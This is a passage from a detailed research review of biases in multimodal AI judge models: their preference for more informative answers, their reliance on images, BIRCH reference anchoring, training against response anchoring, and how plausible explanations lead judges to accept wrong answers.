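| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

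Without the image, GPT-4o scores 1 point lower on the first benchmark and 3 points lower on the second. Two of the LLaVA models do slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without it. These are no longer leading models. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a reward head of only a few thousand parameters beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. But the neglect extends beyond these six judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) altered the question, the image or the answer in more than 1,800 examples and found that 26 models systematically neglected some of the evidence they were given.

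Zou and colleagues describe their judges as "nearly blind" to images, a stronger claim than the score can support. The score is a net figure, so verdicts that become correct when the judge sees the image can cancel out verdicts that become wrong. Checking whether this happens requires dividing the pairs.

### Dividing the pairs by informativeness

Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers, without the image, and had it pick the more informative answer while ignoring correctness. They then sorted the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. I = the judge's accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer, and P = its accuracy where people preferred the plainer one. Then:

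informativeness bias = I − P

A judge has a bias of zero if it is equally accurate in both groups, and 100 points if it always chooses the more informative answer.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o is right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the plainer one, a bias of 59.0 points. The 26.3% accuracy is far worse than guessing because GPT-4o picks the more informative answer in nearly three quarters of those pairs.

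The overall score hides this because such pairs are a minority. People preferred the plainer answer in about 32% of cases, so GPT-4o's accuracy is

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 58.0% + 8.4% ≈ 66%

With an even mix, it would be

0.50 × 85.3% + 0.50 × 26.3% ≈ 56%

Zou and colleagues confirmed this by removing pairs until the two groups were the same size, which lowered the judges' accuracy to around 55%. They regard the balanced figure as closer to the judges' real performance, but that depends on where a judge is used. If the more informative answer is better two times out of three in practice, 66% is the right estimate. If the judge is used to train a policy that learns to add unsupported detail, the plainer answer will be the better one more and more often, and the judge's accuracy will decline as training proceeds.

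The 68/32 mix also means that always choosing the more informative answer, without seeing the image, would match people's choices about 68% of the time. None of the eight judges in the study beat that with an ordinary prompt. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.6%.

The division also explains the low image reliance scores. The image helped more on pairs where people preferred the plainer answer, and removing it increased informativeness bias by as much as 18.6 points. Suppose the image raises one judge's accuracy by 8 points on those pairs and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. Its image reliance score would be 0.32 × 8 − 0.68 × 2 = 1.2 points, which would suggest that the judge barely uses the image even though the image reduces its bias by 10 points.

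### Is it just length?

More informative answers are usually longer, so an ordinary preference for length could produce the same pattern. Zou and colleagues define length bias in the same way as informativeness bias:

length bias = accuracy where people preferred the longer answer − accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer

Length bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge is 32.9 points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is 26 to 31 points less than each judge's informativeness bias. This comparison is suggestive at best, because length and informativeness go together, and a judge that chose answers by only one of them would still show some bias toward the other.

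Their second test is stricter. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer in each pair until it matched the longer one, under instructions to add no information and only repeat or pad what was there. Zou and colleagues kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other and measured informativeness bias again:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After matching length | VL-RewardBench, before | After matching length |
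|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Between 26 and 45.5 points of the bias remain. For GPT-4o, the remainder is about three quarters of the original bias, so telling a judge to ignore length or trimming answers to the same size would leave most of the problem.

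Padding could have inflated these figures, however, because it makes an answer worse to read, and GPT-4o usually padded the plainer answer, which is usually the shorter one. If the judges penalized padding, as GPT-4 penalized repeated text in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, they would have marked down the plainer answer for a reason unrelated to informativeness. The figures could also be too low, because GPT-4o may have added new information despite its instructions. Zou and colleagues don't report how many pairs passed the length check, or whether the padded answers were still the less informative ones.

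### How much of the gap is bias?

The measure uses GPT-4o to decide which answer is more informative, and GPT-4o is also one of the judges. If it tends to call an answer informative because it prefers that answer, the measure itself will make it appear biased. Two results count against this. People who made the same decision from the text alone agreed with GPT-4o on 91 of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-1.6-34B, which was not used for the labelling, also shows slightly more bias than GPT-4o.

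GPT-4o labelled something broader than the word "informative" suggests. Its prompt covers helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and also mentions conciseness. Together these are in effect everything that makes an answer good apart from its accuracy, so the bias can't be attributed to detail, explanation or relevance separately. The judging prompt has the same emphasis, listing helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail alongside accuracy.

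Zou and colleagues treat human annotators as having no informativeness bias by definition, because people match their own labels 100% of the time in both groups. But people also like specific answers. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) varied how well a description distinguished its image from other possible images while controlling for length, and found that people reliably preferred the more specific description whatever its length. When an annotator picks a detailed answer and misses an error in it, the pair joins the first group, and a judge that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The measure can therefore detect a judge's preference for informativeness only where it exceeds people's own.

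Zou and colleagues found many such errors in the benchmarks. They reviewed the labels by hand and evaluated the judges on the corrected data. In one example, which asks how many flags are visible, the annotators had preferred an answer of 27 to one saying there were too many to count, although the photograph clearly shows far more than 27. In another, they had preferred a long explanation that places an American flag to the right of a car and concludes that the car should move left. In both cases the original label favoured the more specific or elaborate answer, which is the same bias that the study attributes to models. Correcting such labels is reasonable, but it also tends to move pairs into the group where judges do badly. The paper doesn't report how many labels the reviewers changed or whether they knew the judges' verdicts.

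Even random labelling errors would create an apparent bias, because they affect the smaller group more. For example, suppose the more informative answer should win 720 of 1,000 comparisons, and annotators mislabel 10% of them at random.

1. Of the 720 pairs, 648 keep the right label and 72 end up labelled in favour of the plainer answer.
2. Of the other 280, 252 keep the right label and 28 end up labelled in favour of the more informative answer.
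3. A perfect judge gets 648 of the 676 pairs in the first group (96%) and 252 of the 324 in the second (78%).

Its informativeness bias would be 18 points, although it never made a mistake. An error rate near 10% is plausible. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70 among several people who annotated 100 of its pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, annotators with that kappa would agree 85% of the time.

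Pairs in which the plainer answer wins may also be harder. An elaborate answer often loses because of one small visual error, and finding it takes a close look at the image. Most of VL-RewardBench was also selected for difficulty. Li, Wei and colleagues tested four small judges on a large pool of pairs, kept the pairs that all four got wrong, and then had people check them. These make up 932 of the benchmark's 1,250 pairs. On randomly sampled pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%. But MLLM-as-a-Judge had no such filter, and GPT-4o's bias is almost the same there.

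Label noise and difficulty probably explain some of the 59-point gap, but they can't explain all of it. Difficulty alone would pull a judge's accuracy towards 50%, and random label errors would have to affect most of the second group to bring a perfect judge down to 26%. GPT-4o clearly leans towards the more informative answer.

### A small bias is not the same as good judgement

A judge can have a low informativeness bias because it is inaccurate. A judge that tosses a coin is right half the time in both groups, so its bias is zero. Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model from Microsoft, has the lowest bias in the study, at 29.5 points. On pairs where people preferred the plainer answer, it is right 39.1% of the time, about the same as Gemini-2.5-Flash at 39.3%. Phi-4's bias is smaller than Gemini's only because it is right less often on the other pairs, at 68.6% against Gemini's 79.9%.

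Leaning towards the more informative answer can be sensible. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 60% of pairs, in both groups. If it picks the more informative answer whenever it can't tell, it scores 100% in the group where that answer is correct and 60% in the other. On the 68/32 mix, that gives an overall accuracy of 87% and a bias of 40 points. If it tosses a coin instead, it scores 80% in both groups, which removes the bias but lowers overall accuracy to 80%.

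Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's leaning from its ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, apply it to judges that accept or reject a single answer. For pairs, let h be how often the judge picks the more informative answer when people do too, and f how often it picks that answer when people don't. Then h = I and f = 1 − P, and the formulas become

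discrimination = z(h) − z(f)

leaning = ½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A coin-tosser scores zero on both measures. A positive leaning favours the more informative answer. Applying the formulas to the accuracies that Zou and colleagues published gives:

| Judge | h | f | Informativeness bias | Discrimination | Leaning |
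|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 73.7% | 59.0 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 60.7% | 40.6 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 60.9% | 29.5 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Phi-4 favors the more informative answer less than the other two judges do, but it is also the worst at telling when that answer should be preferred. GPT-4o isn't much better at this. It picks the more informative answer 85% of the time when people do and 74% of the time when they don't.

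### Correcting the answers before comparing them

The remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, BIRCH, has the judge write a corrected text first and then use it as a reference. It works in three steps:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects mistakes, and removes claims that the image can't support, leaving a comment on what it removed and why. In their illustration, one answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The correction changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that nobody could confirm the exact model from the picture.
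2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor. Valid details from either answer stay in.
3. The judge receives the image, the question, the two original answers and the anchor, and chooses the better answer.

BIRCH runs the first two steps in a single model call, so it needs two calls instead of one. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

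Zou and colleagues compared BIRCH with two simpler references that also need an extra call. In one, the judge writes a caption of the image. In the other, it answers the question itself and uses its own answer. The table gives accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Judge | No reference | Caption | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
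| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 59.1% | 59.1% | 63.1% |

Across all eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH adds between 2.6 and 9.8 points. Judges with weaker vision gain less, since they can't correct errors they miss. The gain doesn't seem to come from the extra computation, because the caption and the judge's own answer also require an extra call and help little. Repeated voting also helps less than BIRCH. Li, Wei and colleagues found that going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's score on VL-RewardBench by 2.4 points, averaged over its three categories, and that some open models got worse with more votes. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the same benchmark by 5.8 points.

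### Why a caption or the judge's own answer falls short

A caption is written without regard to what the answers claim. In the park example, the caption doesn't mention whether the name is visible, so the judge can't use it to rule out the invented inscription, and accepts the inscription.

The judge's own answer has the opposite problem, which another example illustrates. The question asks for the make of a car. Answer A identifies a Volkswagen from its logo. Answer B does the same, adds a sentence about the company, and infers from a charging cable that the car is electric or hybrid. People preferred B. The judge's own answer mentions only the make and the logo, so with that as its reference the judge treats the remark about electric power as speculation and picks A. The BIRCH anchor includes the cable, and the judge picks B. (Someone who wanted only the make of the car might well side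 with A, which is another reason to be careful about treating the human label as the truth.)

Text-only research had already found that a reference works better when it resembles the answer under review. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a model revise the answer and uses the revision as the reference. On three sets of preference pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people 74.9% of the time with no reference, 76.4% with an independently written one and 78.1% with a revised one. For stories, where many different texts can be equally good, GPT-4's ratings were less accurate with references written by people than with no reference. When comparing two answers, RevisEval revises one chosen at random and uses the other for guidance. BIRCH corrects both, so the anchor can include details from each.

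Using its own answer as a reference also makes a judge more likely to repeat its own mistakes. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), another text-only study, found that this kind of reference raised the correlation between a model's ability to answer and its ability to judge by 0.35 on average. The reference therefore helps when the model knows the answer and hurts when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect with images. When GPT-4V worked through the question and the picture in separate steps before judging, its agreement with people fell from 80.6% to 72.8% on a selection of pairs without ties. They suggest that an error in an early step can carry over into the verdict.

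GPT-4o's results in the two groups show the difference between the methods:

| Reference | I | P | Informativeness bias | Length bias | Discrimination | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 | 16.9 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.3 | 1.17 | 0.70 |

The last two columns again come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published accuracies. Both methods make GPT-4o lean less towards the more informative answer, by similar amounts, but only BIRCH makes it better at telling when that answer should win. When GPT-4o uses its own answer as the reference, it rejects the more informative answer more often, whether or not that answer should win, so its bias falls by 10 points but its accuracy doesn't improve.

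### The bias that remains

With BIRCH, GPT-4o still has an informativeness bias of 44.8 points and is still wrong more often than right on pairs where people preferred the plainer answer. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Gemini-2.5-Flash reach 50.7% and 52.0% accuracy on those pairs, which is close to chance. Phi-4's bias falls only from 29.5 to 27.5 points, though its accuracy improves in both groups of pairs.

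Some errors survive the correction step. In one example, the question is how many likes a TikTok user's content had received. Answer A gives the correct figure of 5,200 million, while Answer B gives 5.2 million and describes the chart. The anchor repeats 5.2 million, and the judge picks B because it matches. The prompt for the final step describes the anchor as "reliable and accurate", so a mistake in the anchor can do more harm than one in an ordinary answer.

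Zou and colleagues checked the quality of the anchors by having GPT-5 score them for correctness. Anchors written by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.38, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two sets of original answers. Anchors written by the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. But GPT-5 is also a model judge, and an anchor that combines two answers will usually be more informative than either, so part of the anchors' advantage could come from the same bias toward informative answers.

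The judge can also go wrong when the anchor is right. In one photograph, a boy is holding an oval object, and the question asks what is inside it. Answer A identifies a balloon filled with a light gas. Answer B describes the string, the reflective surface and the smooth material, but never says what the balloon contains. According to the anchor, it contains gas, probably helium. GPT-4o still chose B, on the grounds that it "offers a more detailed description". This choice is wrong even if everything in B is true, so checking B's claims against the image would not have caught the mistake.

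## Fluent answers with one wrong visual fact

The answers that Zou and colleagues compared differed in many ways, so a judge could go wrong over length, detail, relevance or accuracy. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* instead takes a correct answer and changes its claims about the picture, while keeping the format and level of detail the same.

### Three versions of one answer

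Suppose a photograph shows five apples, two of them green, and the question asks how many apples are not green. These invented answers follow the paper's design:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | There are five apples and two are green, so three are not green. |
| Visual error | There are six apples and two are green, so four are not green. |
| Visual and reasoning errors | There are six apples and two are green, so eight are not green. |

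A judge can reject the bottom answer without seeing the photograph, because six minus two isn't eight. The arithmetic in the middle answer is correct but starts from a wrong count, so a judge can only tell that the answer is false by checking the photograph.

The researchers made such versions for questions from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and checked whether judges preferred the correct answer. Existing judges preferred it more than 80% of the time when the other answer had both visual and reasoning errors, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the other answer had only the visual error. The researchers conclude that these judges reliably reject an answer only when its reasoning is also bad.

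The comparison doesn't fully establish that conclusion, because an answer with two kinds of error also has more errors overall. A fourth version, with the right count and the wrong arithmetic, would show how much faulty reasoning matters by itself, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Misreading the image or following the answer

A judge can prefer the false answer for two reasons. It may misperceive the image and count six apples itself. Or it may correctly count five when asked directly but still accept the answer that claims six, which is response anchoring.

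To distinguish perception errors from response anchoring, the researchers also asked the same judge a direct question about the image. When the judge got the comparison wrong, they attributed the error to perception if it also got the direct question wrong, and to response anchoring if it got that question right. The paper also counts it as an error when a judge gives the two answers the same score.

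| Judge | Prefers the correct answer | Error, misperceives the image | Error, response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Flex-Judge-VL-7B is one of the judges that Ko and colleagues trained on written reasoning about text. Perception-Judge-Flex-7B is the same model after the training described below. Response anchoring accounts for more than half of the errors in all three judges, so better visual perception alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

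The percentages are shares of all comparisons, so the share attributed to response anchoring depends partly on how often a judge perceives the image correctly. Suppose Flex-Judge-VL-7B answers 80 of 100 direct questions correctly. Perceiving the image correctly would then help it a great deal, since its 14.1 anchoring errors would be 18% of the 80 cases it perceives correctly, while its 9.4 other errors would be 47% of the 20 cases it misperceives, which is close to guessing.

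Lucky guesses also cause some perception failures to be counted as response anchoring. If a direct question has two plausible answers, a judge that can't make out the detail will still answer correctly about half the time. The miscounted cases are those in which it guesses correctly but still prefers the false answer.

A judge's written reasoning is a poor substitute for the direct question, as one of the paper's examples shows. The task is to find the number of hospital beds per 1,000 people in Russia from an infographic. An answer by Gemini gives 8.2 and has a human score of 1 out of 5, but Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking gives it full marks. Its reasoning lists values for India, Brazil, China, South Africa and Russia as if it were reading them off the chart, with Russia at 8.2. The researchers' trained version of the model finds only the other four countries in the chart and concludes that the answer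 is wrong. The untrained judge may have misread the chart or copied Russia's figure from the answer, and its reasoning would look the same either way.

### Building the training set

The researchers' remedy is to train judges on many sets of three answers like the ones about the apples. They start from MMPR, a collection of preference pairs about images that covers general questions, science, mathematics, charts and documents, and build each set in four steps:

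1. A model such as GPT-5 compares MMPR's preferred answer with the known answer from the original dataset. If they don't match, the researchers discard the example, since an answer can be better than its rival and still be wrong.
2. The model lists three to six visual details that matter for the question but don't appear in its wording, such as a count, a colour or a printed number.
3. The model writes two false versions of the correct answer. One changes visual details and keeps the logic, and the other changes visual details and adds a mistake in the reasoning. The prompt demands the same structure, format and level of detail as the original.
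4. An automatic check removes any version whose final answer is still correct.

The training data has about 3,000 of these sets, although the category sizes in the appendix add up to nearly 3,800. General questions about images make up 45% of the training data.

The method relies on models being better at writing subtle visual errors on request than at finding them. It also holds style roughly constant, as the matched pairs for training policies do. But the automatic check only confirms that the final answer is wrong. A rewrite could pass even if it changed several details, or if it broke the reasoning when it was supposed to keep it intact.

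A judge could also still learn to recognise the false answers by their style, because a model has rewritten both of them while the correct answer comes unedited from MMPR. Inserted errors do carry this risk, since the text-only reward model for POVID could nearly always spot them. Training a judge on the new sets without their images would show how well it can pick the correct answer from the text alone, but the paper doesn't report this test.

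### A reward for the right order

During training, the judge reads all three answers, writes out its reasoning and gives each answer a score. The scores determine an order, and the reward depends on how close that order is to the intended one (correct, then visual error, then both errors):

reward = 1 − (distance from the intended order / largest possible distance)

The paper bases the distance on edit distance, which normally counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. By that count, all five wrong orders of three items are equally far from the right one, at a distance of 2. The rewards that the paper lists do distinguish between them, and they match a different count, the number of times two neighbours have to change places:

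| Order given by the judge | Swaps needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, visual error, both errors | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, both errors, visual error | 1 | 2/3 |
| Visual error, correct, both errors | 1 | 2/3 |
| Visual error, both errors, correct | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both errors, correct, visual error | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both errors, visual error, correct | 3 | 0 |

A judge that ignored the image could still average 0.83 under this rule. If it always put the badly reasoned answer last and guessed between the other two, it would score 1 half the time and 2/3 the other half. Using the image could raise that average by at most 0.17.

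The training algorithm, GRPO, makes up for the small difference in reward. The judge produces five verdicts on each set of answers, and GRPO subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three verdicts rank the answers correctly and two rank the answer with the visual error first. The average is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the correct verdicts get about +0.8 and the wrong ones about −1.2. Rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and 2/3 would give the same results. A verdict in the wrong format earns 0 whatever its order, but the judges learned the format early in training.

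### What training changed

After training, Flex-Judge-VL-7B's perception errors fell from 9.4% to 6.7% of comparisons (a 29% relative drop), and its response anchoring fell from 14.1% to 7.6% (a 46% relative drop). The larger drop in anchoring is what one would hope for from training that teaches a judge to use what it perceives, since 3,000 examples are unlikely to improve its perception much.

However, the test closely resembles the training. Its questions come from a different source, and the researchers removed overlapping examples from the training data, but the false answers in both contain the same kind of edit. A judge that had learned to spot such edits would do well on the test without necessarily getting better at finding errors that models make on their own.

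The ordinary MLLM-as-a-Judge comparisons are a useful check because nobody inserted the errors in those answers. Ranking distance measures how far a judge's order of several answers is from the human order, so lower is better.

| Judge | Agreement on pairs without ties, before | After | Ranking distance, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL, 7B | 62.3% | 64.5% | 0.517 | 0.505 |
| Flex-Judge-VL, 32B | 69.4% | 70.9% | 0.469 | 0.449 |
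| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 4B | 66.3% | 69.1% | 0.498 | 0.444 |

Flex-Judge-VL-7B gained 9.1 percentage points on the edited answers but only 2.2 on ordinary pairs. A smaller gain is expected on ordinary pairs because the better answer often doesn't depend on a visual error, and the human labels contain mistakes. The gain was also uneven, with agreement rising from 64.4% to 70.3% on COCO images but falling from 56.4% to 54.6% on charts and from 65.1% to 62.2% on web pages. None of the three trained judges matched GPT-4o's 73.6% on pairs or GPT-4V's ranking distance of 0.361.

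At scoring single answers, Flex-Judge-VL-7B improved with training but remained well behind GPT-4o. Its average correlation with human scores across the benchmark's 14 datasets rose from 0.303 to 0.350, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. The paper reports a rise from 0.404 to 0.466, which would put the 7B judge ahead, but those two figures are not plain averages and GPT-4o's is.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much the edited answers contributed. The researchers trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B on 10,000 examples in three ways:

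| Training data | Reward | Agreement on pairs without ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62.3% |
| Ordinary MMPR pairs | Right or wrong on each pair | 64.1% |
| Edited answers | Right or wrong on each pair | 64.4% |
| Edited answers | Order of all three | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference pairs gave 1.8 of the 2.5 points, the edited answers added 0.3, and the ranking reward added another 0.4. The researchers don't report how the judge trained on ordinary pairs does on answers with one visual error, which is the comparison that matters most for visual fidelity. Without it, we can't tell how much of the fall in response anchoring depended on the edited answers.

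The researchers also found that their judges still fail when a detail is very small or ambiguous, or when the answer depends on three-dimensional structure or complex spatial relations. They attribute these failures to the underlying models' perception rather than to the training.

### Judging without the right image

Response anchoring predicts that a judge will keep approving an answer when its visual evidence disappears. *MM-JudgeBias*, a benchmark from April 2026, tests this prediction. A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10 with the correct image, then scores the same answer with a black image, an unrelated image, or a black image and no question. Each test has just over 200 examples, and human reviewers rejected questions that someone could answer without the image.

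The measure is the share of the possible drop that actually occurs. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, then

drop = max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

An answer that goes from 9 to 5 loses 4 of a possible 8 points, which is a drop of 0.5. The average drop would be 1 for a judge that always cut the score to 1 and 0 for a judge that never lowered it. Answers that already scored 1 are left out of the average.

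| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image, no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.1 deducted only a fifth of the possible points when it had neither the picture nor the question. Gemini-3-Pro deducted nearly all of them, so the failure isn't inevitable in models from 2025. Larger size and specialized training don't reliably prevent it. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to evaluate answers, did worse on all three tests with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

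Swapping in an unrelated question caused an average drop of 0.98, compared with 0.52 for an unrelated image. Both changes make the answer worthless, but a judge can detect the wrong question from the text alone.

In one example, the judge had to add up figures in a financial report and compare the total with the reported budget. The researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge recognised that the picture was unrelated, decided that this didn't affect the task, and evaluated only whether the answer was internally consistent. As in response anchoring, the judge perceived the image correctly but didn't use that information in its verdict.

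A judge might keep the score high because the instructions demand a number. The researchers therefore reran the tests and allowed three judges to decline. GPT-5 mini declined in 87% of cases with neither image nor question, but in only 9% with a black image and 4% with an unrelated one. On the black-image cases that it still scored, the average drop was 0.12, almost the same as the 0.11 in the original test. It could evidently detect when both the image and the question were missing, but the question and answer together were usually enough for it to give a score.

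Better instructions help somewhat. Telling GPT-5 mini to check the question, the image and the answer increased the drop in its score for a black image from 0.11 to 0.23. A longer prompt that made it set out criteria, inspect each input separately and then combine the findings increased the drop to 0.37. But the longer prompt also made the judge less sensitive to a mismatched question, reducing that drop from 0.995 to 0.85, and slightly less stable under input changes that shouldn't have affected the score.

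These tests are less fine-grained than changing five apples to six. They show whether a judge notices when the image doesn't support an answer at all, so a judge could pass them and still miss a single false detail.

### Rejecting a claim and then following it

False text can also mislead a model when it isn't part of an answer. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose vision-language models and eight decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability without writing out any reasoning. The tasks include spotting factory defects, classifying documents and deciding whether a robot has finished its job. The researchers added to each task a short description that contradicted the image. For a photograph of undamaged wood, for example, the description mentions two holes that look drilled.

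The false description made the decision models get 18.8% of their previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 33.4% for the general-purpose models. The decision models switched to the answer the description suggested in 43% of the factory inspection cases but only 8% of the document cases.

Li and colleagues then used much the same method as the direct question about the image. On 456 examples, they presented each false description by itself and asked whether it was true. They also tried a warning that the added information was unverified, with the instruction "Base your answer on the images, not on the additional claim." The table gives averages for each group of models:

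| Models | Rejects the claim by itself | Wrong decision, all cases | Wrong decision after rejecting the claim | Wrong decision after accepting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision models | 86.5% | 26.4% | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Decision models, with warning | same test | 20.0% | 14.7% | 52.4% |
| General-purpose models | 83.4% | 42.2% | 37.4% | 66.2% |
| General-purpose models, with warning | same test | 34.3% | 27.6% | 68.3% |

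For the decision models, the cases in which they rejected the claim contribute about 0.865 × 21.5% = 18.6 percentage points of error, and the rest contribute about 7.4. So in roughly 70% of the wrong decisions, the model had called the same claim false when it stood alone.

The description did not necessarily cause all of those errors, because the models also make mistakes without it. The effect of the warning gives a better idea of the description's influence. The warning lowered the decision models' error rate by 6.8 points where they had rejected the claim, but by only 2.6 points where they had accepted it. An instruction to trust the image helps mainly when the model perceives the image correctly.

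The 86.5% probably overstates how well the models recognised the claims, since the correct answer to all of these questions was "no". A model that answered "no" every time would have scored 100%. Mixing in true descriptions would have corrected for this.

In the main task, true descriptions lowered accuracy for five of the eight decision models, which also complicates the idea that models simply defer to text. TypeSafe Jev lost 19.0 points with a true description and 22.7 with a false one, so most of its loss seems to come from having extra text at all. The decision model d3 fits the idea much better, since it gained 5.2 points with true descriptions and lost 15.4 with false ones.

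## Wrong answers accompanied by plausible explanations

A false description placed beside a task can change a model's decision. Judges also evaluate answers that come with explanations, and these explanations need not look suspicious. In October 2026, Cai and colleagues published JUPE, a benchmark that holds the image, question and answer fixed and changes only the explanation. They found that ordinary, plausible explanations make judges more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and they call this effect plausibility capture.

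### One answer, six versions

JUPE has 250 questions, drawn from six public datasets of medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. The main set has 180 items, with answers by GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its published percentages correspond to 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The judge sees each answer in six versions:

- **No explanation.**
- **Plain.** GPT-5.4 mini receives the image, the question and the answer, and explains why this is the answer.
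- **Chain of thought.** This is step-by-step reasoning of the kind a model writes while working out its answer.
- **Persuasive.** GPT-5.4 mini rewrites the reasoning to win the reader over, using one of 41 persuasion techniques, but keeps the original evidence.
- **Empty.** A fixed paragraph of about 75 words mentions "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without naming any.
- **Borrowed.** The reasoning comes from a different question in the same domain.

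The plain, chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations run to 80–100 words. One question asks which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita, and the answer is Ethiopia. The plain explanation places Pakistan's line at the bottom and Ethiopia's just above it. This is the kind of evidence the question calls for, but a reader can verify it only by looking at the chart.

Six of the 14 judges are closed models from Google and OpenAI, and the other eight are open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and either "incorrect" rating counts as a rejection. Cai and colleagues set every closed model's reasoning to the lowest level its provider offers, so the main results are based on quick verdicts.

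### Fewer rejections of every kind

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Borrowed | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning lowers the rate at which judges reject wrong answers by 13.8 percentage points, about a third of the original rate. With a plain explanation, judges rate 41.2% of the wrong answers as definitely correct, up from 32.7%.

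Plain explanations reduce the rejection of wrong answers most on questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, where the rate falls from 50.9% to 30.0%. It falls by 8.2 points for charts and 9.4 for medical images.

Overall accuracy hardly registers any of this. It falls from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, and the counts for chain of thought show why:

1. Without an explanation, the average judge rejects about 41 of the 96 wrong answers. With one, it rejects about 27, so it makes 13 more mistakes.
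2. Without an explanation, it also rejects about 20 of the 84 correct answers. With one, it rejects about 10, so it makes 10 fewer mistakes.
3. The net loss is about 3 verdicts out of 180, or less than 2 percentage points.

The open model Gemma 3-27B gains 1.7 to 6.7 points in accuracy, but its rate of rejecting wrong answers falls by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

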